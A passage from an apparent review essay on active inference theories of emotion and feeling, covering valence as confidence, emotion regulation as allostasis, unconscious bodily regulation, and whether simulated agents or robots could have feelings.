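Each average weights the policies' G values by the policies' probabilities. The hungry glucose agent from earlier gave foraging a G of 0.05 and resting a G of 0.75, and chose foraging with probability 67%, so its average G was 0.28. If the next observation raises that probability to 90%, the average falls to 0.12 and the affective charge is +0.16. If the observation lowers it to 40%, the average rises to 0.47 and the charge is −0.19.

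The charge changes the policy precision γ. A higher level of the model infers from this whether things are going well and adjusts γ before the next choice. Lowering γ makes the agent less committed to the plan that scores best, which helps when its plans have stopped working. It also gives habits more influence. Hesp and colleagues tested the agent in a T-shaped maze whose context reversed after the agent had learned it. Whyte and colleagues report that inferring valence improved the agent's performance.

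Because the agent infers its valence from its current level of confidence, valence can stay negative when nothing is changing. This fits the experience of a long illness better than a measure based on rate of change does, and it resembles the theory that fatigue comes from a belief that one can't control one's body. But the agent in the maze has no bodily needs. Hesp and colleagues present the measure's ability to work in any environment as an advantage, but it also means that an agent can have valence in their sense without regulating a body. A starving agent could have positive valence because it knows exactly where to find food, so the unpleasantness of the hunger itself would need a separate explanation.

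*Metacognitive Feelings* treats the two kinds of theory as complementary, with interoception supplying the bodily mechanism and changes in prediction error supplying the valence. Other models give the agent its valence as an observation, so they don't explain where it comes from. Whyte and colleagues describe one in which the agent learned emotion concepts over hundreds of trials that simulated childhood. Agents that had mostly experienced one emotion, such as sadness, were later less accurate at recognising emotions, even after encountering other emotions. In a related model, an agent that expected unusual bodily states mistook its own panic for a heart attack.

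Deane, Miller and Wilkinson (2020), in *Losing Ourselves*, use this idea of confidence to explain the sense of self. They propose that the self is the brain's model of what it wants and can control, and that people feel how well they are adapted to a situation. On this account, people with depersonalization feel detached from themselves because their brain has inferred that it has lost control. Some meditators also report losing their sense of self, but they feel peace instead of fear. In both cases the body presumably keeps regulating its temperature and blood pressure, which suggests that regulation doesn't produce the sense of self directly, though a belief about regulation might. The paper is theoretical and doesn't test its account.

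### Regulating an emotion

In *Emotion and allostatic control* (2026), Caria and Pezzulo treat emotions as a form of allostasis. Fear, for example, raises the heart rate before a person has to run. The psychologist James Gross separates producing an emotion from regulating it, and lists five strategies for regulating one. Caria and Pezzulo connect these strategies to active inference and argue that producing and regulating an emotion are parts of one continuous process.

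A person who dreads giving a speech could use any of Gross's strategies:

| Strategy | Example | A possible translation into active inference |
|---|---|---|
| Situation selection | Declining the invitation | Choosing a policy that avoids the speech |
| Situation modification | Asking for a smaller audience | Choosing a policy that changes what will happen |
| Attentional deployment | Looking at a friendly face | Giving some signals more precision |
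| Cognitive change | Taking a racing heart as readiness | Revising the belief about its cause |
| Response modulation | Breathing slowly | Acting on the body |

Their main addition is to distinguish implicit from explicit regulation. Implicit regulation, such as the automatic rise in heart rate, reduces variational free energy, which concerns present and past signals. Explicit regulation, such as deciding to smile while sad, reduces expected free energy and needs a model that predicts the results of different actions. The two can operate together.

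This account clarifies which calculations an emotion might involve and connects a large psychological literature with allostasis, but it doesn't explain why emotions feel like anything. Caria and Pezzulo describe affect, the feeling state that underlies emotions, as often non-conscious, so on their view an agent could have affect and regulate it without experiencing it.

### Regulation without experience

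The main objection to all these arguments is that bodies do most of their regulating unconsciously. A person in dreamless sleep keeps breathing, and their cortisol starts to rise before they wake. Even when awake, people don't feel their kidneys retaining water. If predictive regulation were enough for feeling, all of these processes should feel like something.

In *From Insentient Allostasis to Adaptive Bodily Selfhood* (2026), Cea argues against Seth and Tsakiris that instrumental interoceptive inference must have an unconscious form as well as a conscious one, because the brain makes interoceptive predictions in both dreamless sleep and waking life. One could reply that sleepers have faint bodily feelings and forget them. This is hard to disprove, but so is the claim that kidneys have faint feelings, so the difficulty of disproving it is little reason to accept it.

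Solms has a better answer, because his theory applies only where automatic regulation doesn't suffice. *The physiology of interoception and its adaptive role in consciousness* similarly holds that homeostatic feelings arise when the body moves significantly out of balance. But some dangerous deviations go unfelt. A pilot whose cabin slowly loses pressure can pass out from lack of oxygen without feeling breathless, since the urge to breathe depends mainly on carbon dioxide. So the size of a deviation can't be what makes it conscious. The brain has to detect the deviation, and something has to distinguish the signals that become conscious from those the brain processes unconsciously.

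Cea suggests that conscious regulation might need two further things. The brain would adjust the precision of bodily prediction errors from moment to moment to suit the situation. It would also have a model of itself that extends into the future and includes actions it might not take. The body can follow its daily rhythm during sleep without either of these. *Consciousness in active inference* also requires a deep self-model, one that evaluates how well the agent's expectations fit the world over several timescales.

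Whyte and colleagues reach a related answer by looking for what existing models of conscious perception have in common. They propose that what a person experiences corresponds to what the brain infers about the world, the body or itself. Experience can't change unless an inference changes, though some inferences can change without affecting experience. On their account, a conscious belief has to be able to inform a choice between alternative policies, whether or not it is actually used to make one. It must therefore change more slowly than moment-to-moment sensation and be precise enough to tell the policies apart.

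Whyte and colleagues illustrate the role of the slower levels with a simulated listener. One level of the model follows individual tones, and a higher, slower one follows the pattern they form. When the researchers made the higher level less certain about how its states change, it almost stopped responding to breaks in the pattern, while the lower level still responded to an odd tone. Recordings from sleeping people show the same difference. The researchers acknowledge that this doesn't by itself explain why sleepers lose consciousness. They suggest that in non-REM sleep, from which people report fewer dreams, signals between the levels also lose precision, which cuts off the slower level. The lower levels could then keep regulating the body even though no belief about the body is available for making a choice.

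Seth is a co-author of this review, so he evidently accepts that active inference alone isn't sufficient for consciousness. One weakness of the proposed criterion is that it comes largely from models of experiments in which people report what they perceive. Reporting is a choice between policies, so a link between consciousness and choice was likely to appear. If children with hydranencephaly have feelings, either the brainstem can compare policies or the criterion is too strict.

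*Conscious experience and emotion* presents a different theory, in which attention constitutes consciousness, whereas in active inference attention only adjusts the weight of signals. The theory also explains pleasantness by a set point, but for the energy of attention rather than for a bodily variable. A link between pleasure and a set point is therefore weak evidence that feelings come from regulating a body.

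### A variable called hunger

Naming a variable "hunger" is not evidence that a simulated agent feels hunger. Khan and Lowe's agent has a "tummy rumble", but it would behave exactly the same if the code called it "low battery". The "valence" in Hesp and colleagues' model could equally be called a confidence signal. Applying any of these theories to an agent requires looking at what its program does.

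Even then, simple programs may meet the conditions too easily. Grimbly and colleagues' forager senses its most urgent need more precisely and compares plans by their predicted outcomes, which looks like a minimal version of both of Cea's ingredients. Few people would conclude that it feels thirsty. If it doesn't, either a conscious agent needs a much richer model of itself, or the conditions are sufficient only in something like an animal brain. Whyte and colleagues claim their criterion is necessary and sufficient for humans and animals with similar brains, and take no position on very different systems.

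The accounts also differ on whether the body has to be real. For Seth and Tsakiris, experience of the world and the self depends on a living body, and *We Are Beast Machines* (2021), an essay in Nautilus, also links conscious experience to being a living creature. On this view, a simulated agent lacks something important, because nothing dies when its energy reaches zero and the program can restart. Solms identifies feeling with a function, so a machine that performs that function might have feelings.

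Lee and colleagues take a functionalist view of internal states, so they think an artificial agent can have them without a biological body. But they are explaining how to build adaptive agents, and an internal state that guides behaviour need not be a feeling. A reply in the forum discussion *When feeling is worth it* makes the stronger claim that the reality of an experience depends on how a system is organised, so lacking a vulnerable body wouldn't make its feelings less real. That follows if functionalism about experience is true, but someone who thinks experience requires life will reject functionalism.

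Giving an agent a physical body doesn't settle whether it has feelings, either. Lewis and Cañamero's robot had a body, but it "died" when a number in its program reached a limit, whatever the state of its motors and battery. A robot that had to keep its own processor powered and cool would be closer to an animal, because failing to do so would destroy the processor that does the regulating. If feeling requires a perishable body, that difference could determine whether a robot can feel. If only organisation matters, there would be as much reason to attribute feelings to a simulation of the second robot as to the robot itself.
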